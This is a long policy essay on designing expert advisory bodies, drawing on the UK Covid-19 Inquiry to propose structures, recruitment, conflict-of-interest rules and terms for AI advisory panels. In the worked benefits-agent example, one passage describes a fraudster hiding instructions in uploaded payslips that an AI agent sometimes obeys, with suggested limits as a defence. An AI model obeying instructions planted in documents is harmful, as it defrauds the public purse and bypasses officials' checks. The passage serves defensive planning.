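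Halpern was defending his own team's record, but hundreds of behavioural scientists shared his doubts and signed an open letter questioning the evidence for fatigue as a reason to delay. Halpern recalled Whitty saying that the findings of behavioural science were "probably common sense to everybody in this audience". The assumption may have gone unchecked because almost everyone feels qualified to predict when people will get fed up, whereas a doctor who needs a forecast of hospital admissions knows to ask a modeller.

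Boris Johnson, then Prime Minister, told the Inquiry that both Whitty and Patrick Vallance had warned him "repeatedly" about behavioural fatigue. His account shifts some responsibility from him to his advisers, though Whitty's public remarks partly support it. Hallett cites behavioural fatigue as an example of advice for which nobody was properly accountable, and blames the overlapping roles of SPI-B and the government's internal teams.

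It is harder to say how much the idea delayed the lockdown. A witness statement to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) attributes the initial delay to fears of fatigue. Pagel, in *How the government failed on behavioural science during the pandemic*, is more cautious. She notes that SAGE recommended a lockdown only a few days, or at most a week, before 23 March. She thinks the idea probably delayed serious consideration of a lockdown, but that nobody can know whether better behavioural advice would have changed the date.

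The advisers had other reasons to wait. They did not know how widely the virus had spread, and the Inquiry found, according to the BBC, that Whitty did not want Britain to be the first country to abandon containment. The 23,000 deaths that Imperial's model links to a week's delay therefore can't all be blamed on a mistaken theory of fatigue.

### The missing economic analysis

SAGE and SPI-M-O were not supposed to consider the economic effects of infections or restrictions, and the government created no equivalent body to do so. It relied mainly on the Treasury, which had no model of how a pandemic would affect the economy. Clare Lombardelli, then the Treasury's chief economic adviser, said it had no "ready-made tool kit". Her colleagues modelled individual measures, such as the effect of closing schools on parents' ability to work. They did not estimate how many jobs or how much output would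 be lost with a lockdown or without one.

Estimating output without a lockdown matters as much as estimating output under one. Suppose output would fall by 20% under a lockdown and by 12% without one, because frightened customers stay at home and workers fall ill. The lockdown then costs 8% of output, but a minister who sees only the 20% figure will think it costs two and a half times as much. Economists call the outcome without a lockdown the counterfactual, and the Treasury thought it could not estimate one for the pandemic.

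Lombardelli had reasonable grounds for caution, because the virus was new and the economic damage depended heavily on how people would react, which she called a huge challenge to the analysis. But Hallett notes that the Treasury did not use SPI-B. The Treasury's economists were struggling with the same uncertainty about behaviour as the modellers, and they too were working without the behavioural scientists.

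The gap became obvious when SAGE recommended the circuit breaker in September 2020. A briefing paper for the Chancellor called the proposal "catastrophic" and advised him to "push back strongly", but did not analyse the economic cost of going without one. In October, Johnson was still asking for "some SERIOUS economic analysis", although he had been receiving regular economic briefings since June.

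In June 2020 officials discussed an economic version of SAGE, but they dropped the idea because the Treasury supposedly had enough expertise of its own. Hallett concludes that this confidence was misplaced. Some of the harshest testimony came from Johnson's advisers Dominic Cummings and Ben Warner, who had often been frustrated with the Treasury. But the Treasury itself conceded that it should have used outside experts more.

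Sharing a tool did not solve the problem either. In January 2021 departments received a simplified epidemic model, meant to teach officials how infections spread and help them ask SPI-M-O better questions. The Treasury modified it, and Angela McLean, SPI-M-O's co-chair, feared that officials would base decisions on the altered version. She had already found "very substantial flaws" in another Treasury model. In the Cabinet Office's Covid-19 Taskforce, by contrast, staff could ask two SPI-M-O members what a model could show, because McLean arranged for them to work there part-time.

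Hallett wants the Treasury to have economic modelling, including counterfactuals, ready from the start of the next pandemic. When it lacks the skills, she wants it to bring in outsiders such as health economists. She also wants the government to develop a single model that combines epidemiology, health and economics. Lombardelli thought such a model unworkable, though other witnesses disagreed. Warner preferred to build up people and structures instead of models. His approach would suit AI better for now, because experts don't yet agree on which quantities a combined model should contain.

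### Scotland, Wales and Italy

In April 2020 the Scottish Government adopted a "four harms" framework, which covered the direct harm from Covid-19, other harm to health, harm to society and harm to the economy. In October the government added a Four Harms Group, which representatives of Public Health Scotland attended. A minister considering whether to close restaurants could then see the likely effects on infections, loneliness and jobs together.

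Scottish officials disagreed about how well this worked. Gary Gillespie, the government's chief economic adviser, thought the approach had integrated economic and social effects more fully than before. Elizabeth Lloyd, the First Minister's chief of staff, said that teams "did not always appear to be hearing each other", particularly about how economic harm and harm from the virus affected one another. A framework also can't supply missing evidence. Hallett found little substantive economic modelling in Scotland or the other three UK nations.

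The Welsh advisory group added a socio-economic sub-group in July 2020 under Jonathan Price, the Welsh Government's chief economist. The sub-group concentrated on medium- and long-term effects, while two economists on another team handled the immediate ones.

Italy's Technical Scientific Committee advised on the virus. In April 2020 the government appointed a second group, made up of economic and social experts and led by the businessman Vittorio Colao, to plan the reopening and recovery. Italy therefore had the range of expertise that Britain lacked, but it did not combine the two groups' work. Ministers had to judge for themselves how one group's proposals would affect the other's aims.

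### Four ways to connect the work

A designer can choose among four basic structures.

| Structure | Pandemic example | What speaks for it | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| One mixed committee | Thuringia's broad committee | Members can challenge a weak assumption as soon as they hear it | One or two people per discipline can't produce a full analysis |
| Linked sub-groups with shared members | The Welsh advisory group and its nine sub-groups | Each subject has a team, and particular people carry questions between teams | The shared members may be too busy, or may only listen |
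| Parallel bodies joined by a central office | The Covid-19 Taskforce in the Cabinet Office | Each body keeps its independence, and ministers receive one combined account | The office may leave out awkward evidence without outsiders noticing |
| A technical body that consults others | SAGE, when it invited specialists for particular meetings | The core group stays small and quick | Members seek help only when they realise they need it |

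Behavioural fatigue shows the danger of the last structure. A technical body will probably remember to consult a lawyer about a statute, but it may not consult a psychologist about something that feels like common sense. A fixed rule would help. For example, before the body sends out any advice, someone from outside the technical group could list the advice's assumptions about how people will behave.

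Linking sub-groups through shared members also fails to create joint work if those members only attend meetings, as the case of SPI-B's epidemiologist shows. In Wales, every sub-group's chair sat on the main group, and where relevant a member of each sub-group also joined its SAGE equivalent. This let information pass reliably between the groups, but shared members also need a task, such as agreeing on the compliance figures that both groups will use.

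The case for a central office is strongest when the disciplines sit in different institutions. Robert Harrison, who headed the Taskforce's analysts, came from national security, where the Joint Intelligence Committee combines evidence from several agencies into a single account for ministers. He told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025) that he had asked colleagues for the domestic equivalent and found there wasn't one. SAGE did this only for science. McLean began attending the analysts' morning meetings around December 2020 and told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) that they formed a "really fantastic" network for collaborators.

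However, according to the Institute for Government, a British think tank, the Inquiry criticised the Taskforce for lacking diverse thinking and being closed to external voices, so that its advice became law with little challenge. A central office should therefore send its combined account back to the contributing groups so they can object before a minister relies on it.

Linked sub-groups are probably the best choice for a body that writes an annual assessment, because each team has time to revise its work after reading the others'. A national government that already has a technical AI institute, an economics ministry and a data regulator needs a central office more than it needs another committee. A mixed committee suits a narrow question that a dozen people can answer from existing evidence.

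### How the AI bodies connect their work

The UN Panel has chosen linked sub-groups. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI lists seven domains in its preliminary report:

- the science of AI and its likely progress
- uses of AI in research, healthcare, teaching and farming
- effects on the economy
- effects on security, wider systems and the environment
- effects on democracy, human rights and the information people receive
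- culture, personal wellbeing and autonomy, and the safety of children
- how people manage and govern AI, and how reliable it is

The seven working groups share drafts and hold open meetings, so they have more contact than SPI-M-O and SPI-B had at the start. But sharing drafts does not require the groups to reconcile them.

The first domain affects all the others. Suppose the science group expects AI agents to complete week-long projects by 2028, while the economics group relies on studies of office workers using older chatbots. Each chapter could be accurate, but a finance minister who read both would not know which future to plan for. Before drafting the 2027 report, the seven groups could agree on two or three scenarios for AI's abilities and use. Each group would then describe what those scenarios meant for its subject, and the science group would check that nobody had assumed an ability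 that AI systems are unlikely to have.

AI institutes can combine technical and social analysis in a single study because they employ their own researchers. Britain's AISI included human influence and societal resilience in its 2025 research agenda, alongside subjects such as cyber misuse. That year Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues, some of them at AISI, published an experiment that measured how far discussing political issues with 19 language models changed the opinions of nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Further training and different instructions made the models considerably more persuasive, but also tended to make them less accurate. The study needed computer scientists to vary the models and social scientists to measure changes in opinion.

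Even that experiment isn't enough to estimate how much AI will affect an election. The researchers recruited people to have these conversations, whereas voters choose whether to discuss politics with a chatbot and can stop whenever they like. An estimate would also need figures on how many voters have such conversations, what campaigns would pay to reach them, and how long the effect lasts.

The American institute has taken a step towards including adoption in its evaluations. Its 2025 evaluation of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported costs and download numbers as well as test results. Download numbers are only a rough guide to adoption, because one downloaded copy may serve a million customers and another may be deleted after an hour.

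The EU's scientific panel will face the same problem when it considers an alert. A test may show that a model can give dangerous help, but to issue an alert about a concrete risk at EU level, the panel also has to consider who can use the model and what they could do with that help. Lawyers and economists should therefore join the work before the panel drafts an alert, so they can influence which evidence it seeks.

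### Do societal questions dilute safety work?

The British government took one side of this dispute when it narrowed its institute's remit. There is a good case for that choice. Few people can test whether a model could help someone build a weapon, and working on other subjects leaves them less time for those tests. Familiar harms also tend to draw attention away from unfamiliar ones, because they already have victims, campaigners and newspaper coverage. And an institute that takes positions on contested social questions may lose the trust of the next government and its access to ministers.

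People on the other side argue that technical findings are of little use until someone works out what they mean in practice. A minister who learns that a model scored 60% on a hacking test still doesn't know whether to warn hospitals. Many safeguards also depend on people, and fail if users click past a warning or staff ignore a monitoring system's alarms. Another argument comes from the pandemic, when technical advisers who had no behavioural scientist beside them answered behavioural questions themselves.

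Part of the disagreement comes from confusing societal topics with societal expertise. An institute can decline to study bias in hiring and still need an economist to work out whether criminals would find an AI-assisted attack profitable. Most arguments about dilution concern the choice of topics, and they are much weaker against hiring people who make the work on chosen topics more accurate.

Technical work still competes for money with social and economic analysis, and the right balance depends on what limits the advice. If an institute can't yet tell what a model can do, another tester is more useful than a sociologist. If it has many test results that departments don't know how to use, a sociologist or economist is the better appointment.

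### From a test score to a useful estimate

The benefits department's proposal to let AI agents update claimants' records shows how much further analysis a test score needs before it can inform a decision. All the figures here are invented.

| Who contributes | What they add | Estimate so far |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning researcher | The agent makes 98% of test changes correctly | 2 wrong changes in every 100 |
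| Statistician | Real files are messier than test files, and accuracy on the pilot's records is 97% | 3 wrong changes in every 100 |
| Economist | Offices would give the agent about 100,000 changes a month in the first year | 3,000 wrong changes a month |
| Psychologist | Officials who must approve every change catch 70% of mistakes at first, but only 40% once they are used to the agent | 900 to 1,800 uncaught mistakes a month |
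| Benefits lawyer | A third of the mistakes cut a payment to which the claimant is entitled | 300 to 600 people underpaid each month |

The minister now knows that, despite the reassuring 98% score, hundreds of people a month could lose money even with an official approving every change. The economist can also estimate what the approvals cost. If each takes five minutes, officials spend about 8,300 hours a month on them, or roughly £167,000 at £20 an hour. The approvals prevent between 1,200 and 2,100 mistakes a month, at about £80 to £140 per mistake.

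The specialists can't just work one after another, because their figures affect one another. Suppose the developer improves the agent so that only 1 change in 100 is wrong. With mistakes so rare, the officials may pay less attention and catch only 20% of them. Then 800 of the 1,000 mistakes would still get through, hardly fewer than the 900 in the best case before the improvement. If the psychologist had finished work before the new test, the department would have expected a much larger gain, the same error that results from holding behaviour constant in an epidemic model.

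Working together, the group might find an option that was not in the original commission, such as requiring officials' approval only for changes that reduce a payment. If those are a fifth of the total, checking all 20,000 a month would cost about £33,000. The lawyer's estimate implies that they include 1,000 of the 3,000 mistakes. If the lighter workload helps officials keep catching 70%, they would prevent 700 underpayments at about £48 each, and 300 people would still be underpaid. The other 2,000 mistakes, including overpayments, would go unchecked, and the minister would have to decide whether that was acceptable.

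A security specialist would then ask about deliberate misuse, which the average error rate leaves out. Suppose a fraudster can hide instructions in an uploaded payslip, and the agent obeys them once in every 20 attempts. A gang that submits 2,000 such payslips overnight would succeed about 100 times. The proposed checks would miss every case because these changes increase payments. The department could limit how many increases the agent may make in an hour and require an official to approve unusually large ones.

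## Selecting members and protecting their independence

The group advising the benefits department needs a security specialist, a psychologist and a lawyer, and someone has to choose them. An official in a hurry will probably phone people they have worked with before. The British government recruited SAGE in much the same way in January 2020.

### Recruiting beyond familiar names

Patrick Vallance and Christopher Whitty drew up SAGE's first invitation list with its secretariat. Hallett found that they had no "systematic process" for ensuring the experts were varied enough. They picked people in the most relevant fields, including modellers who had worked on earlier emergencies such as Ebola. Vallance acknowledged a tendency to choose scientists who were already "known", which he considered a "risk to diversity".

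This made sense because the virus was spreading, and someone who had modelled Ebola for the government could start at once and knew what officials could use. But people gain that experience by being on an earlier list, so the same names tend to appear on the list in each emergency.

The sharpest complaint was about the modelling group, SPI-M-O. Leon Danon, a modeller at the University of Bristol, told the Inquiry that researchers from Imperial College London and the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine dominated it. He thought a broader group would have given more robust advice from the outset. As a modeller from another university, Danon was not a neutral judge, and Hallett cites no comparison of what other teams' models would have shown in March 2020. Still, colleagues often share data, code and assumptions, so a committee that relies on two institutions has fewer chances to catch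 a shared mistake.

Recruitment was no more open elsewhere in the UK. The Scottish group grew out of existing networks. In Northern Ireland, Ian Young chose the members after talking to Michael McBride, then asked them to suggest others. Some sub-group members in Wales thought discussions sometimes lacked challenge because the membership was narrow.

Hallett recommends that the Government Office for Science keep a register of experts willing to serve in a range of emergencies, and refresh it regularly through open calls for applications. Officials could also use the register to find chairs for sub-groups and to rotate members during a long crisis.

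The UK Government (2026) replied in March that the office already had a register and would improve its selection processes during the year. It was much less keen on open calls, which it called a "longer-term ambition". It worried that they could attract too many applicants, take too much work to assess, and make the register too large to use in a crisis. It said it might limit calls to particular gaps in expertise. It also warned against relying on the register alone, because an emergency may require skills that nobody had thought to list.

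That last point is right, but the UN Panel's experience suggests that the other difficulties are manageable. According to the United Nations, its open call, which ran from 25 September to 31 October 2025, drew more than 2,600 applications for 40 places. If two reviewers each spent twenty minutes on every application, they would need about 1,730 hours in total, roughly one person's working year. A British call for people with a few missing skills would probably take much less time.

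Time is the bigger obstacle to open calls. The UN took twenty weeks from opening its call to the start of members' terms. If SAGE had started a process that long on 22 January 2020, it would have finished in June, well after the first lockdown began. Open calls are therefore useful before an emergency, but officials will still need to phone people during one.

An open call doesn't make the final choice transparent. The United States complained about how the UN had chosen its Panel, even though the UN had published its criteria. Rejected applicants can't learn from a list of criteria why the reviewers preferred someone equally distinguished. A selection committee could publish its scoring scheme and the number of applicants who reached each stage, grouped by region and type of employer, which would explain more without embarrassing anyone.

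AI advisory bodies also draw on some of the same people. Yoshua Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report and co-chairs the UN Panel. Amandeep Gill, who coordinates the Panel's secretariat, appears on an early UK Government list of the Safety Report's advisory panel. This overlap helps the two projects avoid duplicating work, but a minister who reads the same conclusion in both reports should not treat them as fully independent opinions.

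### Women on the committees

Most pandemic committees also had more men than women. Van Daalen, Bajnoczki and colleagues (2020), in *Symptoms of a broken system*, counted the men and women on 115 Covid-19 task forces in 87 countries. Men were the majority on 85.2% of them and women on 11.4%, while four (3.5%) had gender parity.

The 85.2% figure is more informative than the parity figure, because parity is a strict test that a committee of seven, for example, can't meet. Women make up about 70% of the world's health workforce, though a smaller share of its senior posts, so the 85.2% suggests that governments overlooked many qualified women.

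The study does not show that gender imbalance made the advice worse. It counted members, grouped advisory bodies with decision-making ones, and did not compare what balanced and unbalanced committees recommended. Fairness and a wider choice of experts are good reasons to recruit more women, even without evidence that doing so lowers death rates.

Lucy Yardley, who co-chaired SPI-B, described one way selection can become unintentionally unfair. Only people who could free up a lot of time from their jobs and homes could contribute much to the group. An expert caring for young children while schools were closed might have had to decline even an open invitation.

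The UN Panel has 19 women and 21 men, although most members work in computing, a largely male field. The UN General Assembly had made gender balance a selection criterion.

### Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland at SAGE

Jim McMenamin, from Scotland's public health service, attended SAGE from its first meeting on 22 January 2020. SAGE also invited Peter Halligan, the Chief Scientific Adviser for Wales, to that meeting, but he did not go because his job did not cover health. Rob Orford, the Welsh adviser responsible for health, had to ask for an account of the meeting. Orford first attended on 11 February as an observer and became a participant on 5 March.

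Northern Ireland was not invited to the first meeting. McBride observed some meetings from 7 February, but Young was ill until late March and joined as a full participant on 29 March, six days after the lockdown began.

The distinction between observers and participants mattered because observers largely stayed out of the debate. Once he was a participant, Young stressed that the epidemic could develop differently in Northern Ireland because it was part of the island of Ireland and separate from Great Britain. This was scientific information as well as a national concern, and SAGE would have benefited from hearing it in February.

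The three devolved governments had other sources of information. The four nations' chief medical officers met frequently from 24 January, and the devolved governments usually attended COBR. Hallett was still surprised that SAGE had not invited all three governments from the start. She recommends that each government nominate a few people, and that SAGE decide who participates and who observes based on their expertise.

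The British government says it has made the necessary changes, but its version differs slightly. It treats the three chief scientific advisers as the main representatives and will invite them as observers by default. In a health emergency it will also invite the chief medical officers. Orford held neither post, so in a repeat of January 2020 he would still need someone else to nominate him as a deputy or request a place for him. Inviting people according to the subject of the emergency would be safer than inviting them by job title.

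### Regional balance on the UN Panel

SAGE is not meant to represent every part of the country, whereas the UN Panel must have "balanced geographic representation". The table sorts the forty Panel members' nationalities, as the UN lists them, into the UN's five regional groups, with Türkiye and the United States in the Western group.

| Regional group | Panel members | Share of the Panel | Share of UN member states |
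|---|---|---|---|
| Western Europe and others | 15 | 38% | 15% |
| Asia-Pacific | 10 | 25% | 28% |
| Africa | 8 | 20% | 28% |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 4 | 10% | 17% |
| Eastern Europe | 3 | 8% | 12% |

The Western group's share of the panel's members is about two and a half times its share of states. But it does much of the world's AI research, and a panel chosen only for scientific reputation would probably give it an even larger share. The members have 37 nationalities between them, a much wider range than most scientific committees have.

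Members' nationalities don't always show where they work, however. Only two members are American, but eight hold posts at universities in the United States. Of the eight Africans, at least three work mainly in North America or Europe. Someone who teaches at Princeton has easier access to computing power and funding than a lecturer in Kampala, and may notice different problems. Members who work abroad may still know their home countries well, and some also run research centres there. The UN could publish members' workplaces alongside their nationalities when it reports on regional balance.

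The limit of two members per employer is a useful safeguard that SPI-M-O lacked. It prevents two institutions from supplying half the panel, though members can still share a teacher, a research tradition or a funder. Princeton and ETH Zurich have both reached the limit.

### Should governments nominate the experts?

Tony Oweke reports for the Council on Foreign Relations that developing countries wanted governments to have more say in nominations and that richer countries objected. The compromise in the resolution was an open call with "due consideration" for government nominees, but it does not specify how much weight a nomination carries.

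Both sides had a point. A government knows its own experts and may pay more attention to a report that one of them helped write, but it may also nominate someone who won't embarrass it. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* records that, during the vote on the members, Ukraine objected to Russia's nominee because of his links to Russian institutions, including a leading state-owned bank. The nominee, Andrei Neznamov, is a managing director at Sberbank and chairs Russia's national AI ethics commission.

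The Assembly voted on all forty names together, so Ukraine could not vote against him alone and abstained on the whole list. Separate votes would have let powerful governments block individual critics. A better arrangement would allow written objections before the vote and have an independent committee decide whether they revealed a serious conflict of interest.

The International AI Safety Report avoids much of this dispute because governments nominate its reviewers but not its writers. Many reviewers on the early list were officials, including the American nominee, a deputy general counsel. This resembles SAGE's distinction between participants and observers, except that the reviewers, unlike SAGE's observers, may criticise the argument.

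### The World Health Organization's secret committee

In 2009 an Emergency Committee of outside experts advised Margaret Chan, the head of the World Health Organization (WHO), on whether to declare swine flu a pandemic. She declared it one in June, which activated some governments' contracts to buy vaccine. The WHO named the committee's chair but kept the other members' names secret to protect them from outside pressure.

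The outbreak was milder than many had feared, and governments ended up with vaccine they did not need. In June 2010, Cohen and Carter's *WHO and the pandemic flu "conspiracies"* reported that scientists who had helped write earlier WHO guidance on pandemic flu had received money from drug companies. People wondered about the members of the secret committee too, but could not check their interests because the WHO did not publish their names until August 2010, when it declared the pandemic over.

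A review committee chaired by Harvey Fineberg, an American public health scholar, reported in 2011 that it had found no evidence of malfeasance. But it criticised the WHO for not disclosing the members' identities and interests sooner. It thought secrecy might suit a one-day consultation but not a committee that served for many months.

The committee's critics were therefore wrong to assume that industry ties explained its advice, but they couldn't check because the WHO had kept the members' names secret. The secrecy was meant to protect members from pressure, but it also exposed them to suspicion. Publishing the names would have attracted some lobbying, which clear rules on contact with companies could have limited.

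### The UN Panel's ties to industry

The public can see who sits on the UN Panel but not what interests those members have. The resolution requires candidates to disclose all financial, professional and personal conflicts when they apply and, if appointed, throughout their terms. It requires the UN to publish information about donations to the Panel, but not these disclosures.

The four members with main jobs at large American technology companies work for Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Meta and Salesforce. Judging by the biographies, no member works for OpenAI or Anthropic. Other members also have commercial ties. Besides the Sberbank director, one member co-founded the Spanish company Multiverse Computing, another co-founded an AI firm in Poland, and another is a founding partner of an AI services firm.

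In *Secretary-General's Press Conference on the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence* (February 2026), Guterres described the panel's members as "independent of any government, company, or institution". This accurately describes their role, since they serve in a personal capacity and should not take instructions. But some still receive a salary, and perhaps shares, from companies that their reports may affect.

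Maria Ressa was more candid about this when she briefed the General Assembly in June. According to UN Transcripts, she said the Panel had felt the pull of governments and of a field heavily funded by industry, and had to remain vigilant. She was confident that it had "held the line". Outsiders cannot easily judge whether it did from her assurance alone, so published declarations would support her claim.

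### The UN Panel's donors

The General Assembly asked the UN to support the Panel "within existing resources", which gave it no new budget. At the February press conference, a journalist asked how an organisation running out of money could support the Panel. Guterres said he had no doubt that the UN would find funding. In June, Bengio told the General Assembly that meeting in person had been vital and asked governments to keep funding such meetings.

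According to Tucker and colleagues, the Panel's first report names four donors: Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund whose wealth comes from technology. They object that the report gives no amounts or conditions and does not separate money from help in kind, but they stress that this is not evidence of capture. Their own article makes the kind of disclosure they want from the Panel. It states that one of its authors, Virginia Dignum, served on the UN body that recommended creating the Panel, and that their publisher has received money from the Omidyar Network.

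A more serious accusation followed on 25 September, when *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that the Panel had close ties to donors who had financed the AI companies it was assessing. The headline named the companies as OpenAI and Anthropic and presented the UN's reply as an acknowledgement of conflicts.

The accusation could be correct even if the UN has followed every procedure it describes. The UN's public statements cover members' disclosures and the Panel's independence from UN staff, but not whether a donor to the Panel has also invested in a company.

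Acknowledging a conflict of interest is not admitting bias. The resolution requires disclosure because it assumes that some candidates will have conflicts. A tie to a donor is more worrying if the donor could influence the choice of subject, the writers or the wording. The Panel's first thematic brief, published four days before Ahmed's article, examined a break-in by OpenAI's agents, an unflattering subject for a company that donors supposedly wanted to protect.

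Bias could also work in the other direction. A donor who fears advanced AI may want more attention to catastrophic risks, and a company may welcome rules that its smaller rivals can't afford to follow. Tucker and colleagues noticed that the preliminary report's emphasis on catastrophic risks resembled the research interests of some of the Panel's most prominent members. They asked the Panel to explain how it had ranked its subjects, but did not question those members' integrity. They also proposed pooling donations so that no one could link a government's money to a particular publication.

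### Does the Panel need people from AI companies?

Companies know things about their systems that they do not publish, and their staff have practical experience that few academics can match. An engineer who has run safety tests on a new model can tell the Panel which results are easy to misread. Without such people, the Panel could end up relying on published papers about older systems and miss easy precautions that developers already know how to take.

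Employees usually have a duty to keep their company's secrets, which weakens this argument. Appointing someone from Google DeepMind does not give the Panel access to Google's unpublished test results. The member mainly contributes general skill, which former employees and some academics also have. Oweke also notes that people have accused some of the companies of suppressing unfavourable research by their own staff, who may find it no easier to be frank on an international panel.

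Excluding company employees would not remove industry influence, because companies fund much academic AI research and a professor may depend on one for computing power, a grant or a student's job. Declarations of interest should cover these ties as well as salaries and shares. National AI institutes need similar rules for staff they hire from developers, because those staff may still own shares in their former employer.

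A designer has four main options.

| Option | What it would mean for a company employee | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Serves as a full member after publishing their interests | Readers learn of the conflict but can't tell whether it affected the text |
| Recusal | Leaves the discussion and drafting when their employer has a direct interest | On broad subjects, almost every question may affect the employer |
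| Witness status | Gives evidence and answers questions, but does not draft or decide | Witnesses may withhold awkward facts |
| Exclusion | Cannot join | The body loses some current practical knowledge |

Other scientific bodies already handle disclosure in several ways. According to Tucker and colleagues, the European Medicines Agency has a searchable database of individual declarations, and the WHO now discloses interests before meetings and reports. The UN's climate panel keeps declarations confidential but has a standing committee review them.

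Recusal would have been fairly simple for the brief on the OpenAI incident. Microsoft owns a large stake in OpenAI, while Google and Meta compete with it, so the employees of all three should have stepped aside. The Panel would still have had 37 members. But nearly every page of a chapter on the safety of advanced AI affects all three companies, so their employees could contribute little to it if they stepped aside each time.

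Under its rules for the scientific panel, the European Union (2025) excludes experts who are not independent of any provider of AI systems or general-purpose models. In its call for applications, the European Commission (2025) also reserves at least four-fifths of the places for people from EU or associated states.

Excluding company insiders hurts the EU panel less than it would hurt the UN. The EU panel can ask the Commission to demand information from a developer, so it needs insiders less. Companies can also take part through the Advisory Forum, which includes industry and other interested groups. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026) describes the panel and the forum as two of the three advisory bodies under the AI Act.

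The Oxford submission, *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input*, likewise proposed that the UN's experts have no direct ties to industry or government. The ban on government ties would disrupt the present Panel more than the ban on industry ties, because it could exclude Yutaka Matsuo, who chairs a Japanese government committee on AI strategy, and members who work at public research agencies.

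For the UN Panel, the best choice is probably to make current employees of major AI developers witnesses rather than members from the next term, and to publish every member's interests now. Until then, the four such employees on the Panel could step aside from any text about a particular company and let others draft the chapters on safety and regulation. Witnesses should answer written questions, and the Panel should publish any refusal. Executives already have another place in the UN's work on AI. Common Dreams, an American news site, reports that a company chief executive co-chairs a separate UN commission on AI.

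### When a minister dismisses the whole committee

Conflicts of interest can also give a government an excuse to remove advisers it dislikes. On 9 June 2025 the American health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., dismissed all 17 members of the vaccine advisory committee whose ranking of essential workers and older people had caused controversy during the pandemic. He accused the committee of persistent conflicts of interest and said replacing them all would restore public trust. Two days later he named eight replacements, several of whom had publicly criticised vaccines or vaccination policy.

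The committee already required members to declare their interests and abstain from certain votes. Kennedy could have required fuller declarations, or removed only members with a serious undeclared conflict. Instead, he dismissed every member, whether or not they had a conflict.

His department gave the additional reason that the administration could not have appointed a majority until 2028 if the existing members had served out their terms. Staggered terms are meant to prevent such a sudden takeover, but they failed because the secretary could dismiss members at will.

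The American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical groups sued in federal court in Boston, relying partly on the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972, which requires a committee to be "fairly balanced in terms of the points of view represented". In March 2026 Judge Brian Murphy found that the new committee probably broke the law, and he suspended the appointments and the committee's votes. His order was provisional, so it did not settle whether Kennedy could choose such a committee.

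The balance rule gives outsiders something to enforce, and British advisers have no equivalent, but the rule is vague. A government can argue that vaccine critics add a missing point of view, and some American judges have doubted whether a court can measure balance. The rule would be easier to enforce if a committee's charter listed the kinds of expertise the committee must include. A court can check whether a vaccine committee has an immunologist far more easily than it can decide how many vaccine critics the committee needs for balance.

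A legal challenge also takes time. Nine months passed between the dismissals and the judge's order, and the new committee voted on vaccines in the meantime. An AI body that lost its members for that long could miss several new generations of models.

Because SAGE has no permanent members, a government can exclude an unwelcome expert without dismissing them, simply by no longer inviting them. Publishing a list of regular participants, with a short explanation when someone leaves, would make this easier to notice.

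### Two American task forces

The balance rule generally does not cover groups made up only of federal officials, such as the White House's Coronavirus Task Force. Anthony Fauci's independence there came from his scientific reputation and his protection as a career civil servant. The task force's design did not require the President to include a scientist who disagreed with him.

President Trump's current AI task force also acts more like an executive body than an advisory one. In December 2026, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that the task force had given leading AI companies until 31 December to hire outside auditors. A committee of independent scientists could only recommend such a deadline.

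A government may well need both a task force and an independent advisory committee, but putting a respected scientist on a task force does not make the task force independent. An AI task force that wants independent advice should ask a separate committee whose members it cannot dismiss for an unwelcome answer. That committee could then say publicly whether the auditors were looking for the right things.

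### Terms of appointment

Most SAGE advisers worked without pay, often for extremely long hours. Hallett recommends standard terms that state each person's role, responsibilities and likely time commitment. She wants governments to pay members who have to spend time away from their main jobs, and offer support services and advice on personal and online security. The terms should cover security from the first day, because some pandemic advisers received threats.

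The British government says it already gives participants guidance on their role, wellbeing services and security. It plans to update the terms by 2027 and to explain when it might compensate universities, other institutions and companies whose staff spend long periods on SAGE. Compensating employers would not help self-employed experts, and a university may keep the money without reducing the adviser's teaching.

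UN Panel members also appear to be unpaid, according to Citizen Portal's *UN Secretary‑General submits 40 nominees for independent scientific AI panel* (2026), an automated summary of a February press briefing. Yet Bengio said most members attended two or three meetings a week while writing the preliminary report. If each meeting lasted two hours and took another two to prepare for, that was roughly ten hours a week, a quarter of a full-time job.

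Unpaid work on this scale favours people with generous employers. A technology company can easily give a researcher ten hours a week, whereas a lecturer with four classes to teach may have to work at night. Leaving members unpaid to keep them independent can therefore make them more dependent on whoever does pay them. Paying all forty members $60 an hour for ten hours a week would cost $24,000 a week. The UN could publish a single rate and pay it from a pooled fund, so that no member knew which donor had paid for their time.

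Members should serve fixed, staggered terms. The terms of the UN Panel's forty members all end on 11 February 2029, and the resolution does not say whether they can serve again. The UN could therefore lose the whole Panel at once, including everyone who knows how the working groups function. For the next Panel, the Assembly could appoint a third of the members for two years, a third for three and a third for four, then give every successor a three-year term. The membership would then change gradually, and no later selection round would decide all of it.

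Fixed terms protect advisers only if the rules also limit dismissal. The UN resolution has no procedure for removing a member, which protects the Panel's forty members from angry governments but leaves no clear remedy if one of them conceals a conflict of interest or stops attending. The rules could list a few grounds for removal, such as a serious undeclared interest, misconduct or repeated absence. An ethics committee with no ministers or donors on it should hear the member's side, decide the case and publish its reasons.

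## Reporting agreement, uncertainty and dissent

An advisory body needs a way to turn its members' views into advice. Suppose twelve advisers discuss whether a new AI agent is safe enough for government use. Eight think it is, three think it isn't, and one thinks nobody can tell yet. The chair could report the majority's view, set out all the views side by side, or look for wording that all twelve accept. Each choice would give a different impression to a minister who wasn't at the meeting.

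### How SAGE wrote its advice

SAGE issued a consensus statement, a single agreed text giving the group's central view. Hallett traces this approach to Dame Deirdre Hine's review of the British response to the 2009 to 2010 swine flu pandemic. In July 2010, Hine recommended that ministers across the UK receive "a unified, rounded statement of scientific advice".

During the Covid-19 pandemic, SAGE's statement took the form of minutes. Its secretariat in the Government Office for Science drafted them after each meeting, and the co-chairs, Patrick Vallance and Christopher Whitty, approved them before they were circulated in government. Vallance and Whitty therefore had final say over how the group's conclusions were recorded.

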